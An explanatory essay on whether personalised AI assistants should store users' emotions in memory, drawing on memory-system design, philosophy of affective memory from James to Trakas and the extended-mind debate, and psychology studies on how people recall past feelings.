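# Emotional state as part of stored memory in personalised AI assistants

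## What an assistant stores about a user, and where emotion could enter

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to reply to the text they receive. At first, these assistants started every conversation with no memory of earlier ones. Since 2024, their makers have been adding a memory feature that keeps notes about the user and draws on them in later conversations. For example, a user who mentions a gluten allergy in May doesn't need to mention it again in June. OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in April 2024, and Anthropic now turns it on by default for individual users of Claude.

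The makers' own examples of what an assistant stores are mostly practical, such as project deadlines, camera equipment and where to have dinner. But people also tell assistants about losing a job or a parent. A note about such an event can record only what happened, or also when it happened and how the person felt. Recording the feeling causes most of the difficulty, partly because "feeling" could mean several quite different things.

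### How the notes come about

Stored memory means the entries about a user that an assistant keeps after a conversation and can use in later ones. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) distinguishes between what a model learned in training, which sits in its billions of numerical parameters, its context, which is the text available to it during the current exchange, and what the surrounding application keeps for later. Telling an assistant about a resignation almost never changes the parameters. Instead, the application saves a note, in storage that may look much like an ordinary database, and pastes it back into the context on another day.

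Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the research, describes the process as a loop. Leaving out the terms for goals and outside feedback, it comes to this:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t, R(M_t, x_t)), \qquad M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t)$$

At step $t$ the user sends a message $x_t$. A reading function $R$ selects part of the store $M_t$, usually a small part, and the model $\pi$ produces an answer $a_t$ from the message and that selection. A writing function $U$ then updates the store. The answer also feeds into this update, which is why Du warns that a single bad entry can contaminate the store for many steps. In Loomba and Leong's example, a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the system concludes that the user can eat gluten. Once saved, the error keeps affecting recommendations.

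A language model usually writes the memories too, following the developer's instructions. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) reproduces one such instruction, based on the memory system Mem0. Under this instruction, the model turns a conversation into at most sixteen short statements, each labelled as a fact, preference, intention, rule or other. The information to keep includes personal details, important dates and relationships, plans, professional details and "wellness preferences". Feelings are not on the list. Nothing rules them out, and a model might file one under "other", but a short-lived feeling doesn't fit the instruction's focus on durable facts.

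Some systems also filter what they store. The experimental support assistant in *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) has an allowlist meant to keep incidental remarks out of long-term memory. Claude does not store sensitive subjects by default. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says these include health, race, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity and "other similar areas". The list does not mention feelings, so it is hard to tell from outside whether Claude would store a remark about crying.

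The simplest form of memory store is a list of short entries, such as ChatGPT's saved memories, which are details that the user asked it to keep or that it picked out as useful. Claude's current memory is a set of short files, one per topic, which users can open and correct. New entries have to fit with old ones. According to *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Mem0 handles this by choosing for each candidate entry whether to add it, update an existing entry, delete one or do nothing.

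Another form is the running summary, a digest that software rewrites as conversations accumulate. An older version of Claude's memory did this every 24 hours. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, describes a background process that reviews many past chats and synthesises what it finds. Summaries pick up things nobody asked the assistant to remember, but they also lose details over time, which Du calls summarisation drift. Each round of compression drops details that came up rarely, so an instruction given once, on the first day, may be gone by the third round, however important it was. A feeling that someone mentioned once could be lost in the same way.

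An assistant can also keep old transcripts unchanged and search them when needed. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude does this through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages related to the current question and adds them to the model's context. Nobody has to decide in advance which remarks to note, and any remark the search finds is in the user's own words.

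Products combine these forms, and deleting one copy of the information can leave another in place. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude. An assistant can therefore keep a note about a user after the only record of what the user actually said is gone.

Retrieval, the step that selects stored records and gives them to the model as it answers, most often works by similarity. Software converts each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with related meanings close together, and fetches the entries nearest to the current message. A request for dinner ideas can therefore bring up the gluten allergy without mentioning it. But this method can miss the useful record. Du gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?", where the useful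 record is the crash log from two sessions ago but the most similar sentence in the store may be something else.

Some stored information reaches the model without a search. *MMAG* (Zeppieri, 2025) describes a design that puts a biographical sketch of the user before the conversation, in a system message that serves as standing background. Entries about particular events would carry timestamps and be retrieved when something triggers them. The sketch can therefore influence every reply, whereas a note about one day in March reaches the model only when it is retrieved.

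### Remembering an event and having a note about it

Developers often label their memory stores "episodic" and "semantic", terms from psychology. Endel Tulving proposed the distinction in 1972, though he wrote in 1987 that the idea was "not at all original". In his 1972 definition, which Renoult and Rugg quote in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, episodic memory concerns "temporally dated episodes or events" and the relations among them. He first defined semantic memory as the organised knowledge a person needs to use language, and later widened it to knowledge of the world. For example, remembering giving a talk in Budapest is episodic, while remembering that Budapest is the capital of Hungary is semantic.

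In Tulving's 1972 account, semantic memory contains no record of how its contents got there. The same can be true of an assistant's memory. Du gives the example of a user who corrects the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February. The system replaces the three dated episodes with one general fact, that the user prefers day before month. For date formats, nothing useful is lost by discarding the episodes.

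The comparison with human memory doesn't go much further. Tulving came to define episodic memory by the experience of remembering. In *Episodic Memory*, he lists the ideas he had built into the concept by then: self, subjective time and "autonoetic consciousness", roughly the awareness of having lived through the event oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) describes a person who knows that she visited the CN Tower as a child, but only because her parents told her later. The event is from her own life, but she remembers it only semantically. The philosopher Christoph Hoerl similarly contrasts remembering an event with being able to describe it because of a diary entry.

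An assistant that reads a note about a user's bad day is like someone reading another person's diary, because it has a record of a day it doesn't remember. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) states that "an external log is not yet autobiographical memory". When a technical paper calls a store episodic, it is safest to take the term to mean only that the entries describe dated events.

### When it happened and when the assistant wrote it down

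"Dated" can refer to event time, when something happened in the user's life, or record time, when the assistant wrote it down. *Time and Space* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that either can come first. The record comes before the event when someone buys a ticket on 26 January to travel on the 28th, and after it when someone imports a 2023 photograph in 2024. A system with only one timestamp cannot answer both "when did this happen?" and "what did you know at the time?"

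Keeping separate fields for when a fact was true and when the system stored it is easier than filling them in correctly, because people talk in relative dates. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) points out that a phrase like "last Friday" becomes ambiguous after several conversations. The database in *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) has both fields, but the software that calls it supplies the first date, which is typically just the time of the conversation. The first field may then only show when the user mentioned an event, rather than when it happened.

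Cheng and colleagues add another quantity, the period during which a fact is true. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" has to become "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip, or the assistant will keep recommending restaurants in the wrong country. Feelings make this harder. A person may be out of work for months but in tears for only ten minutes, and an entry with no end date treats both as current.

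### One conversation, four records

Suppose that on 3 March a user tells her assistant that she left her job that day and cried in the car afterwards. The assistant might store any of these:

- (a) "User left her job."
- (b) "3 March: user left her job. She said she 'cried in the car afterwards'."
- (c) "3 March: user left her job. Emotion: sadness, 0.8."
- (d) "User is emotionally fragile about work."

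The Mem0-style instruction would probably produce record (a), which is true and reveals less about her than the others do. But it has no date, so a model that receives it in November cannot distinguish a recent resignation from an old one. The record also doesn't indicate that the day was hard, so the model might congratulate her.

Record (b) keeps the date and adds reported emotion, a feeling that the user stated in her own words, although here she reported crying and didn't name a feeling. People cry from grief, relief or exhaustion, and (b) doesn't give the reason because she didn't. If she had waited until 10 March to mention it, a careful system would still put 3 March as the event time and 10 March as the record time. The record leaves out some things, such as whether she joked about it or felt fine by the evening. It also keeps a private moment almost word for word in a company's database.

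Record (c) replaces the wording with an emotion label, made up of a category and a number for its intensity. This is inferred emotion, because the system attributed the feeling to her without her having stated it. *Anticipate and Learn* (2026) describes a working version, which tags user messages with one of seven labels (surprise, anger, sadness, joy, fear, disgust or neutral) and an intensity between −1 and 1. Labels are useful because software can sort and count them, and can look up how the user was feeling around three o'clock yesterday. Inference also helps because users state less about themselves than a system could use. Xu and colleagues make this point about preferences, where explicit statements are informative but sparse and developers often fall back on inference.

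But (c) contains a claim that she never made. The seven labels don't include relief, so if she felt relief, the software had no correct label to choose. Without the scale, we can't tell how much sadness the 0.8 represents, or whether it indicates the strength of the feeling or the software's confidence in the label. A system could keep the quotation next to the label so that she could at least see where the label came from, which she can't do with (c).

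Record (d) belongs to an emotional profile, a lasting description of how a user tends to feel, detached from any single event. It treats how she felt on one afternoon as a trait. The system in Du's date-format example generalises in the same way, but it had three corrections to go on and its conclusion was harmless. Record (d) omits the date, the event and her words, and nothing in it will ever expire. If it goes into the standing background, it may be in the model's context when she asks for help with a cover letter.

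Researchers have designed stores like these. *Significant Other AI* (2025) proposes to keep events with their "emotional tone" in one part of the store and links such as "presentations → anxiety" in another, so the store would hold both something like (b) and something close to (d). (It calls the links "affective memory", a term used elsewhere for the disputed idea that a past emotion can itself be stored and recalled.) *PersonaVLM* (2026) scores the user on five personality traits and blends each new estimate into the old score. The new estimate's weight falls from about a half at the start to a tenth by the fiftieth update, so a bad week early on would move the score about five times as far as the same week later. The score doesn't show which conversation moved it.

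So a claim that an assistant "stores emotion" could refer to (b), (c) or (d), and an argument about one of them may not apply to the others. The objection that labels are wrong applies to (c) and probably to (d), but hardly to (b). The records also differ in which questions they can help answer. *MemEmo* (2026), a test of memory systems, includes questions like "why was the user upset ten months ago?" Record (b) supplies an event and the user's tears, and (c) supplies the event and a guess about how she felt. Record (a) doesn't show that she was upset, and (d) doesn't include any particular event.

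The first disputed question is whether (a) is therefore incomplete or just a shorter true record. *Memory Bear AI Memory Science Engine for Multimodal Affective Intelligence* (2026) treats emotion as a dimension of memory itself rather than a label attached at the end, which would make (a) defective from the start. The second is whether an assistant can identify the feeling correctly when it has only what the user typed, and when her own account of that day may change. The third is whether it should keep the feeling at all. Reassuring answers to the first two would not settle this, since she might agree with every word of (b) and still not want it on file.

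## Philosophical arguments on whether a past emotion is part of a memory

Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1890s about whether a past emotion is part of a memory or only accompanies it. The answer partly determines whether a record such as "User left her job" is incomplete or just short. If the feeling belongs to the memory in the way a colour or a sound does, a record without it is missing part of the memory, whereas leaving out a feeling that only accompanies the memory is more like leaving out the weather that day.

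Philosophers don't dispute that a person can remember the fact that she was sad, or that thinking about a sad event can make her sad. In *Emotions and Memory*, Teroni accepts both and says the dispute is about a third possibility, affective memory, which he explains by comparison with sight. Someone who remembers a river can recall the fact that she saw it, but she can also picture it, as if she were briefly seeing it again, although she knows she isn't. An affective memory of sadness would similarly be as if she were feeling the sadness again, and the question is whether anyone has ever had such a memory.

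### James, Titchener and Claparède against affective memory

The American psychologist and philosopher William James thought that a past emotion is not part of a memory. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he wrote that thinking about the cause of an old emotion produces "not remembrances of the old grief or rapture, but new griefs and raptures". This followed from his theory that an emotion is the feeling of changes in one's own body, so that "we feel sorry because we cry". When someone thinks about a friend who died, the thought sets off nearly the same bodily changes as the death did. She feels her throat tighten now, so by James's definition she has a present emotion. In his view, we can remember that we went through grief but not how it felt.

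Edward Titchener, a British psychologist, tried to explain cases where a feeling seems to come back by itself. Trakas (2021), in *No trace beyond their name?*, a history of the dispute, quotes his example of feeling a tremor of fear as he passes a building where he was flogged as a boy, though he isn't thinking about the flogging. Titchener thought the sight of the building revived the old ideas without his noticing, and that these unpleasant ideas produced the fear afresh. But this reasoning can explain away any example, since nobody can show that an unnoticed idea was absent. He also argued that even if an old fear did return, nobody could recognise it as old, because a revived fear and a new one feel the same.

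In 1911, the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède developed the argument that a person cannot feel an emotion as past. Suppose a man tries to recall an old sadness. If he looks at his past self from outside, like a spectator, he knows that this person was sad but feels nothing. If he puts himself back into the scene, he feels sad, but the sadness belongs to his present self.

One argument has three premises: a memory has to represent something earlier, an emotion is the awareness of changes in the body, and awareness of a racing heart can only represent the heart racing at that moment. If all three are true, no felt emotion is a memory.

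Claparède also distinguished between conserving an effect of a past emotion and representing that emotion, and this distinction doesn't depend on any theory of emotion. An old fright may leave a trace that makes someone jumpy years later, but the jumpiness isn't about anything that happened, so it doesn't represent the fright.

The second premise is weak. Claparède conceded that he had not disproved affective memory, and that someone could still establish it by refuting James's theory of emotion or by finding some difference between remembered emotions and present ones. The third premise isn't secure either. The thoughts around a feeling might place it in the past, just as an album can supply the date of an undated photograph. François Pillon, a French philosopher on the other side of the dispute, suggested roughly this in 1901.

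### Ribot's case for affective memory

Théodule Ribot, a French psychologist, introduced the term "affective memory" in 1894 and distinguished two kinds. In false, or abstract, affective memory, a person recalls an event and knows what emotion went with it, but feels nothing. In true affective memory, the emotion and its bodily changes come back, and the person recognises the emotion as a repetition because it is weaker than the original and feels familiar.

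Ribot's view is closer to James's than it may seem. Ribot agreed that such feelings usually return after a person remembers the circumstances, as when someone remembers a funeral and then feels grief. James would have accepted this sequence and denied only that the grief is a memory. The weakness of the grief doesn't settle who is right, since new emotions can be weak too.

Ribot's successors proposed a better test, based on whether the feeling fits the person's present life. Frédéric Paulhan gave the example of the scholar Émile Littré. In old age, Littré was overcome by the memory of a young sister who had died in his childhood, although her death had long since stopped moving him. Since the grief didn't belong to Littré's current concerns, Paulhan took it to be his childhood grief returning. By contrast, warmth at the thought of a friend is just a present feeling about the friend. Ludovic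 Dugas described a case from his own childhood, when his dying mother spoke to him about her death. He had kept only an indescribable sadness from that moment, and from it he could partly reconstruct her face and voice. If he was right about the order, the feeling came before the images, which is the reverse of what James would expect. But Titchener would have replied that some unnoticed idea came before the sadness, and Dugas couldn't rule that out.

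Claparède rejected the test of fit, using the example of a cheerful man who sees a funeral procession. The experience clashes with the man's mood, but it is still a perception rather than a memory. Trakas finds the example unpersuasive, but it does show that a clash isn't enough on its own. The test also misses any affective memory that agrees with the present. If a woman felt relieved to leave her job in March and feels the same about it in November, nothing clashes, so the test can't establish whether the relief is old or new.

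According to Trakas, neither side proved its case. Ribot's supporters described their experiences at length but offered few arguments, nobody seems to have answered Claparède, and the term "affective memory" dropped out of academic debate around 1930.

### Debus and Trakas

In *Being emotional about the past*, Debus (2007) rejects what she calls the "Memory-Claim", the view that an emotion about an event in one's own past is a memory of the emotion one had at the time. She argues that no version of this view works, and that all such emotions are new responses to the past event.

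Trakas (2022), in *Different Ways of Being Emotional about the Past*, sets out the argument in order to attack it. Some emotions about the past clearly aren't memories, such as shame at something that amused us at the time. A defender of the Memory-Claim therefore has to add conditions, and the obvious ones are that the present emotion resembles the old one and was caused by it. Debus replies that these wouldn't be enough even for an ordinary visual memory. Imagine someone who has a clear image of a blue car coming towards him and insists that it is a memory. Shown some colour samples, he picks green as the colour of the car. He isn't using the image as information about the past, so it would be strange to call him someone who remembers a blue car. Her argument then runs:

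1. An experience is a memory only if the person relies on it directly, without further inference, to judge how things were.
2. A reasonable person doesn't rely on her present emotion about an event to judge how she felt at the time.
3. So a present emotion about a past event is not a memory of the earlier emotion.

The second premise rests on the example of a wedding. When a guest thinks about the wedding now, she feels happy and a little worried about the couple. It would be odd for her to conclude from that alone that she felt the same way on the day. She would need other evidence, such as remembering that she had a huge smile and shed a tear.

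Both premises have critics. Some philosophers define memory by its causes, regardless of whether the person believes they are remembering. In their standard example, a man paints a landscape that he thinks is imaginary but that he saw as a child. They say he is remembering without knowing it, which contradicts the first premise. Trakas challenges the second premise by describing her memory of a burglar who played Russian roulette with her. Her heart pounds and her fingers go numb, which lets her know that she was terrified then. The example doesn't isolate the role of the feeling, because anyone would infer terror from the event alone. But it is at least plausible that after a trauma the feeling itself is good evidence of the past emotion.

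Trakas also objects that Debus's argument is circular. Because it starts from emotions that the person is having now, it can hardly avoid concluding that they are present emotions. The same reasoning would rule out visual memory, yet a wedding guest can know that the bride wore red because she remembers seeing the dress, without seeing a red dress now. She can likewise remember feeling happy without being happy now, and Debus should have examined that case. The argument does overlook it, but the charge of circularity goes a little too far. Ribot thought that one state could be both a present emotion and a memory, and the argument excludes that possibility only through its premise about evidence.

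Trakas traces the mistake to James. If fear is nothing more than a racing heart, then a racing heart during remembering is present fear. She prefers to define emotions as appraisals, or assessments of how something affects what a person cares about. This lets her distinguish several cases, which she illustrates with a woman who sees her husband enter a hotel with a colleague. In the following days, the memory brings back anger and humiliation. This is a present emotion but not a new one, because the woman's assessment of the event hasn't changed. Then she learns that it was a business meeting, and the memory brings relief, which is a new emotion. In another version, he really was unfaithful, but years later she has a different life and no longer minds. She still remembers the event as a betrayal and may notice a faint stirring in her body. Trakas calls this a quasi-emotion, which has most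 of the parts of an emotion but lacks the present concern that would make it one.

This conclusion, like James's, follows from a definition. A follower of James would call the faint stirring a faint emotion. Teroni raises a further problem about valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an emotion. It is hard to see how a state could be only "as if" unpleasant, because a state that seems to hurt does hurt. He leaves open whether this is essential to feelings or just how human minds happen to work.

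### Splitting the emotion, or adding a narrator

In *Remembering emotions*, Retkoceri (2022) suspects that scientists and philosophers have been talking past each other. He distinguishes remembering the bodily response from remembering the conscious feeling, using the example of a dog that chased him when he was a child.

To remember a bodily response, such as sweating at the sight of a dog, someone only has to have learned the response and to have it now because of that learning. He doesn't have to feel anything. Researchers study this kind of memory when they train animals to fear a sound.

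Remembering the feeling takes more. Call the fear he felt at the time $E_1$ and the fear he feels now $E_2$. Having felt $E_1$ and now feeling $E_2$, he remembers the fear only if:

- $E_2$ is sufficiently similar to $E_1$;
- had $E_1$ been substantially different, $E_2$ would have been different to match;
- the original experience is what put him in a condition where thinking back produces $E_2$.

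The last two conditions exclude coincidences. If he had completely forgotten the dog and a friend told him the story, he might well feel a similar fear, but it would come from the story.

James could accept that people sometimes meet every one of these conditions and still describe the result as a new fear. A charging dog was frightening at the time, and thinking of it is frightening now for the same reason, so the two fears would match even if the second were entirely new. To answer him, Retkoceri has to show that the earlier feeling, and not only the earlier event, shaped the later feeling, which is hard to establish outside a laboratory, as he partly admits. His account does make clear that much of the disagreement is about the word "remember".

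Arcangeli and Dokic (2018), in *Affective memory*, observe that the emotional significance of a past situation often comes through in present memory "in a modified form". They explain this through imagination. As Michaelian, Debus and Perrin (2018) summarise it in *The Philosophy of Memory Today and Tomorrow*, the explanation involves a narrator as well as the person who lived through the event and the person who remembers it. All three may be the same person, but each has a separate perspective. The narrator's emotional perspective influences how the rememberer feels, and this gives the memory its emotional part. The philosopher Philip Gerrans similarly proposes that when we remember pain, we empathise with our past selves, simulating what it was like to be in pain without simulating the pain in full.

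These proposals fit the common experience of feeling moved by one's own story, but they raise a problem about accuracy. A woman who has told friends several times how she walked out of her job may now feel triumphant whenever she recalls it, and the triumph might come from the telling. Even if the result is called an affective memory, it is not necessarily a reliable guide to how she felt when she left on 3 March.

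### What carries over to a written record

All these arguments concern feelings that someone has while remembering. An assistant's record is a sentence in a database, and no one in this debate disputes that a sentence can describe a past feeling. James accepted that we can remember that we grieved, and Retkoceri sets such memories aside as a different subject. Ribot called it "false" affective memory when someone remembers an event and knows that a certain emotion went with it. This description fits an entry like "3 March: user left her job. She said she was relieved" well.

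The dispute between James and Ribot doesn't decide what an assistant should store. Whichever of them a developer agrees with, the assistant can store no more of the emotion than a sentence saying that the user felt relieved, because retrieving the entry won't revive the relief. Designers who treat emotion as a dimension of memory itself therefore can't appeal to Ribot, even if he was right about people. They need to show that keeping the sentence is useful.

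Some of this reasoning still applies to AI assistants. If Debus is right that a person shouldn't infer her past feelings from her present ones, then a note of her feelings made on the day is evidence she may not be able to reproduce later. How often people misjudge their past feelings is a question for experiments on recalled emotion. Claparède's distinction between conserving an effect and representing an event is also useful. For example, a running personality score conserves an effect of a bad week without representing the week.

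The philosopher Katja Crone argues in *Affective Time Travel*, an essay on the Blog of the APA, that people also remember how a whole phase of life felt, such as late adolescence or the first weeks in a new city. These feelings are a background to everything that happened in the period, so no single episode contains them. Crone is describing phases that have ended and that the person herself can look back on, so her argument doesn't clearly support storing an emotional profile, even though a profile isn't about a single event either. A profile entry such as "User is emotionally fragile about work" has no end date, and software wrote it about someone who may never have seen her life that way.

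### Testing the records with relief in place of grief

The remaining issue is whether a record without the feeling is incomplete or misleading. A record is incomplete for a given question if it doesn't contain the answer, and every record is incomplete for most questions. A record is misleading if a sensible reader would draw a false conclusion from it.

Suppose the woman who cried in her car on 3 March was crying with relief. She had spent a year wanting to leave her job. In November she asks her assistant whether to apply for a similar job at a rival firm.

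The memory "User left her job" is true but incomplete, because it doesn't record whether leaving was a loss or an escape. An assistant that assumes leaving a job is a blow may treat the rival firm as a chance to recover what she lost, but the missing feeling does no harm if the assistant asks her why she left.

If the record also includes her words, "cried in the car afterwards", it contains more truth but is more likely to mislead, because most readers will take the tears for distress. So adding emotional detail doesn't always give readers a more accurate picture of what happened. An emotion label such as "sadness, 0.8" would be worse, because it would be false. "Emotionally fragile about work" would turn that false reading into a description of her character.

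Recording what she said she felt avoids these problems. "She said she was relieved" is short, true and useful in November. But if she never named the feeling, the careful options are to ask her or leave it out. A guess would make the record look complete, so the assistant would be less likely to ask.

Trakas's account of appraisal offers a better argument for calling the bare record defective. The woman in her example remembers a betrayal, not a man entering a building. Similarly, the user may remember 3 March as the day she got out. If so, "User left her job" describes the same event without its meaning, so it isn't a shortened version of her memory.

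This is partly persuasive, but the missing part is how she saw the event, and a record can hold that without an emotion word. "User left her job, which she had wanted to do for a year" would guide the November conversation as well as "relieved" would, and perhaps better, because it also gives the reason. The assistant should store even that only if she had said so. In practice, then, a record of the circumstances can often serve the purpose of a stored feeling, but it can't replace one entirely. Two people may leave equally bad jobs on the same terms, one relieved and the other ashamed, so only her own account can show how that day was for her.

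### How she felt then and how she feels now

A record that does include the feeling has to make clear when the person had it. In *The Mess Inside* (2012), the philosopher Peter Goldie distinguishes how someone felt during an event from how she feels about it when she looks back. He describes a "triple ironic gap" between the two perspectives, because the person looking back may know more than she did at the time, judge the event differently and have different feelings about it. Trakas applies the idea to the woman outside the hotel, who was angry when she saw her husband go in and is relieved once she learns about the meeting. Both feelings are real, and neither corrects the other.

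In the job example, the user might be relieved in March and regretful in November, after her savings have run out. If the assistant overwrites "relieved" with "regrets leaving", it loses a true fact about March, but if it keeps only "relieved", it may congratulate her on a decision she now thinks was a mistake. A single emotion field, like a single timestamp, can record only one point in time. Two dated entries can preserve what she said in March and in November, and a third may record that she no longer remembers why she was so glad to go.

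A remark that could apply to both times is harder to date. On 10 March, she says, "I'm so relieved I left." This is evidence of how she feels that day. She may also have felt relieved when she resigned on 3 March, but she hasn't said so, and she might have been frightened then. An assistant that files the remark under 3 March makes an inference that Debus thinks a reasonable person wouldn't make about herself. Trakas also allows that someone may re-experience some of the old anger while feeling a new disappointment, so even a truthful answer to "how do you feel about it?" might need more than one word.

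Trakas draws on psychological research suggesting that most emotional memories eventually close, meaning that the event stops mattering to the person even though she remembers it well. A stored entry with no end date doesn't close, so the model may bring up a feeling the user got over long ago. Debus thinks that present emotions about our own past help us develop a balanced sense of self. If so, an assistant that keeps reminding a user of her original feeling could interfere with the newer one, though whether this happens in practice is an empirical question.

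### Otto's notebook

In the discussion so far, the assistant's record is separate from the user's memory and may or may not match it. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that an outside record can be part of a person's own memory. If this applies to assistants, what the record leaves out might matter more.

Clark and Chalmers give the example of two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down useful information in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she consulted her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed this before he consulted his notebook, because the notebook entry does for him what the stored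 memory does for her, and it shouldn't matter whether the information is kept inside or outside the skin.

They don't extend this to everything a person could look up. Otto's notebook qualifies because he uses it constantly, can easily get at its contents and trusts what he reads without checking. They add that he consciously endorsed the information earlier and that it is there for that reason, although they are less sure that this condition is necessary.

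One objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and learns where the museum is when he reads it. Clark and Chalmers answer that this complicates the explanation unnecessarily. Nobody says that Inga believes the address is in her memory and then finds out what it is.

Other objections are harder to dismiss. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001), argue that marks in a notebook have meaning only by convention, whereas the meaning of genuine thoughts doesn't depend on convention. Robert Rupert, in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), points out that human memory has characteristic features that notebooks lack. For example, people remember words better when they produced them themselves, and old associations interfere with learning new ones. If psychologists gain nothing by putting Otto's notebook and Inga's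 memory in one category, it is simpler to say that Otto is good at using a tool. Kim Sterelny, in *Externalism, Epistemic Artefacts and the Extended Mind* (2004), adds that other people can tamper with an external store, so a sensible person has to stay on guard in a way that she needn't with her own memory.

Sterelny's point applies especially to an AI assistant, where a company runs the store and a model writes the entries. Even if we accept the argument about Otto, the records in the job example mostly fail to meet its conditions. The user doesn't need to look up whether she left her job. In ordinary use the record goes to the model, and she may see only the answer. Retrieval can miss the relevant entry, so the information isn't reliably available even to the model. She could read the list of memories, as users of Claude and ChatGPT can, but few people would do so to find out about their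 own lives.

The records differ in how well they meet the conditions about trust and endorsement. She would probably accept "She said she was relieved" on reading it, and the words are there because she said them, although telling an assistant something isn't the same as deciding to write it down. She never endorsed "sadness, 0.8" or "emotionally fragile about work", and she would have reason to reject both. An inferred emotion is therefore a poor candidate for being part of her memory on Clark and Chalmers's own terms, much like a remark that somebody else wrote in Otto's notebook without his knowledge.

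Some users could be much more like Otto. A person with memory loss might ask an assistant to note how each day went, then check those notes every morning and rely on them. The note "You were relieved to leave" could then serve the same role as a remembered fact does for other people. It would supply a fact without bringing back the feeling, so it wouldn't show that Ribot was right. It also wouldn't show that a good record has to contain feelings, since Otto's notebook may be part of his memory even though it contains only addresses.

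If an assistant's notes were part of the user's mind, a wrong entry would be more serious. Clark and Chalmers suggest that if the mind extends into the environment, interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. An assistant that changed "relieved" to "sad" while condensing its notes would then be altering what the user believes about her own past, and she might have no other memory of the day to check it against.

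## Experiments on how people remember what they felt

A user who finds "sadness, 0.8" in her assistant's memory will probably check it against what she remembers feeling. Psychologists have measured how reliable such a check is by asking people how they feel soon after an event, then asking the same people months or years later how they felt at the time. These experiments compare the two reports, so their results don't depend on whether a recalled emotion is really a memory.

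### Recalled feelings shift towards present ones

In July 1992, Ross Perot abruptly withdrew from the US presidential race. In *Reconstructing memory for emotions*, Levine (1997) asked 227 Perot supporters to rate their emotional reactions and say how they interpreted his decision. Perot then re-entered the race. After the November election, 147 of the supporters recalled their first reactions and gave their current opinion of him.

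Those who thought well of Perot in November remembered more hope and less anger than they had reported in July. Those who had turned against him remembered less hope than they had reported, but just as much anger. Levine found no general tendency to exaggerate past emotions. She concluded that people partly infer how they felt from what they now think of the event. A later review, *Sources of Bias in Memory for Emotions* (Levine and Safer, 2002), added current emotions, efforts to cope and personality traits as influences on how people remember their feelings.

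Levine, Murphy and colleagues (2021), in *Remembering Facts versus Feelings in the Wake of Political Events*, tested the idea on more people. About two days after Donald Trump's election in 2016, 571 participants rated how happy, angry and scared they felt about it, each from 1 to 9. Almost six months later they recalled those feelings. The researchers combined the three ratings into one number, $E$, and scored each person's accuracy as a percentage:

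$$E = \text{happiness} - \frac{\text{anger} + \text{fear}}{2}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = 100\left(1 - \frac{|E_{\text{felt}} - E_{\text{recalled}}|}{16}\right)$$

The 16 is the largest possible error, since $E$ runs from −8 to 8. Average accuracy was about 91%, which means an average error of about one and a half points. Only 22% of participants recalled the same overall feeling they had reported, while 41% recalled a more negative one and 37% a more positive one.

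The score also misses some mistakes. Someone who had been frightened but remembered being angry could score 100%, because the formula treats anger and fear alike. The averages suggest that something like this happened, since participants overestimated their anger by 0.28 points and underestimated their fear by 0.30 points in recalling them. For an assistant that stores emotion labels, confusing the two would mean a wrong label.

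The best predictor of error in people's memories was whether their feelings about the election had since changed. Those whose feelings had become more negative overestimated their earlier anger and fear, while those whose feelings hadn't changed showed little bias. A second study, of 733 people after Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion, produced much the same pattern.

The American sample included 33 people with Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory, a rare ability to recall the details of days long past. They answered 62% of the questions about the campaign correctly, against 51% for everyone else, but they were no better at recalling their feelings. This calls for some caution about the suggestion that a record of the circumstances can stand in for a record of the feeling. It isn't strong evidence against it, because the questions covered facts such as the date of the first debate and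 not the participants' own reasons for feeling as they did.

Group averages can make recall look more accurate than it is. *Sources of Bias in Memory for Emotional Reactions to Brexit* (Schmidt, Muzzulini and colleagues, 2021) followed 96 people who had wanted Britain to stay in the European Union. Within two weeks of the referendum result, they rated their negative emotions on hearing the news at an average of 6.03 out of 10. Eighteen months later, they recalled them as 5.89 on average. But 47% recalled weaker emotions than they had reported and 43% recalled stronger ones, so the errors largely cancelled out. Their current feelings about Brexit explained the link between how important they now thought it was and how bad they remembered feeling.

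Other studies do find an overall bias. *Overestimating the intensity of negative feelings in autobiographical memory* (Castillo, Fan and colleagues, 2024) found that people remembered their negative feelings after the 9/11 attacks, and their stress during the COVID-19 pandemic, as more intense than they had reported at the time. The difference may lie in the events, since an election pleases some people and upsets others, whereas almost everyone found the attacks and the pandemic distressing. The direction of the bias can also vary. *Experience and memory of time and emotions two years after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic* found that people remembered the first lockdown as less boring than they had rated it at the time, but also as less happy. A developer therefore couldn't correct a user's recollection by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

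People seem to have more trouble naming a past emotion than rating its strength. Castillo and colleagues describe earlier work by William Hirst and others, who asked people to say in their own words how they had felt about the 9/11 attacks. A year later, people gave a label similar to their first only about 40% of the time. Unlike an open question, a list of emotions to rate may remind people of what they felt.

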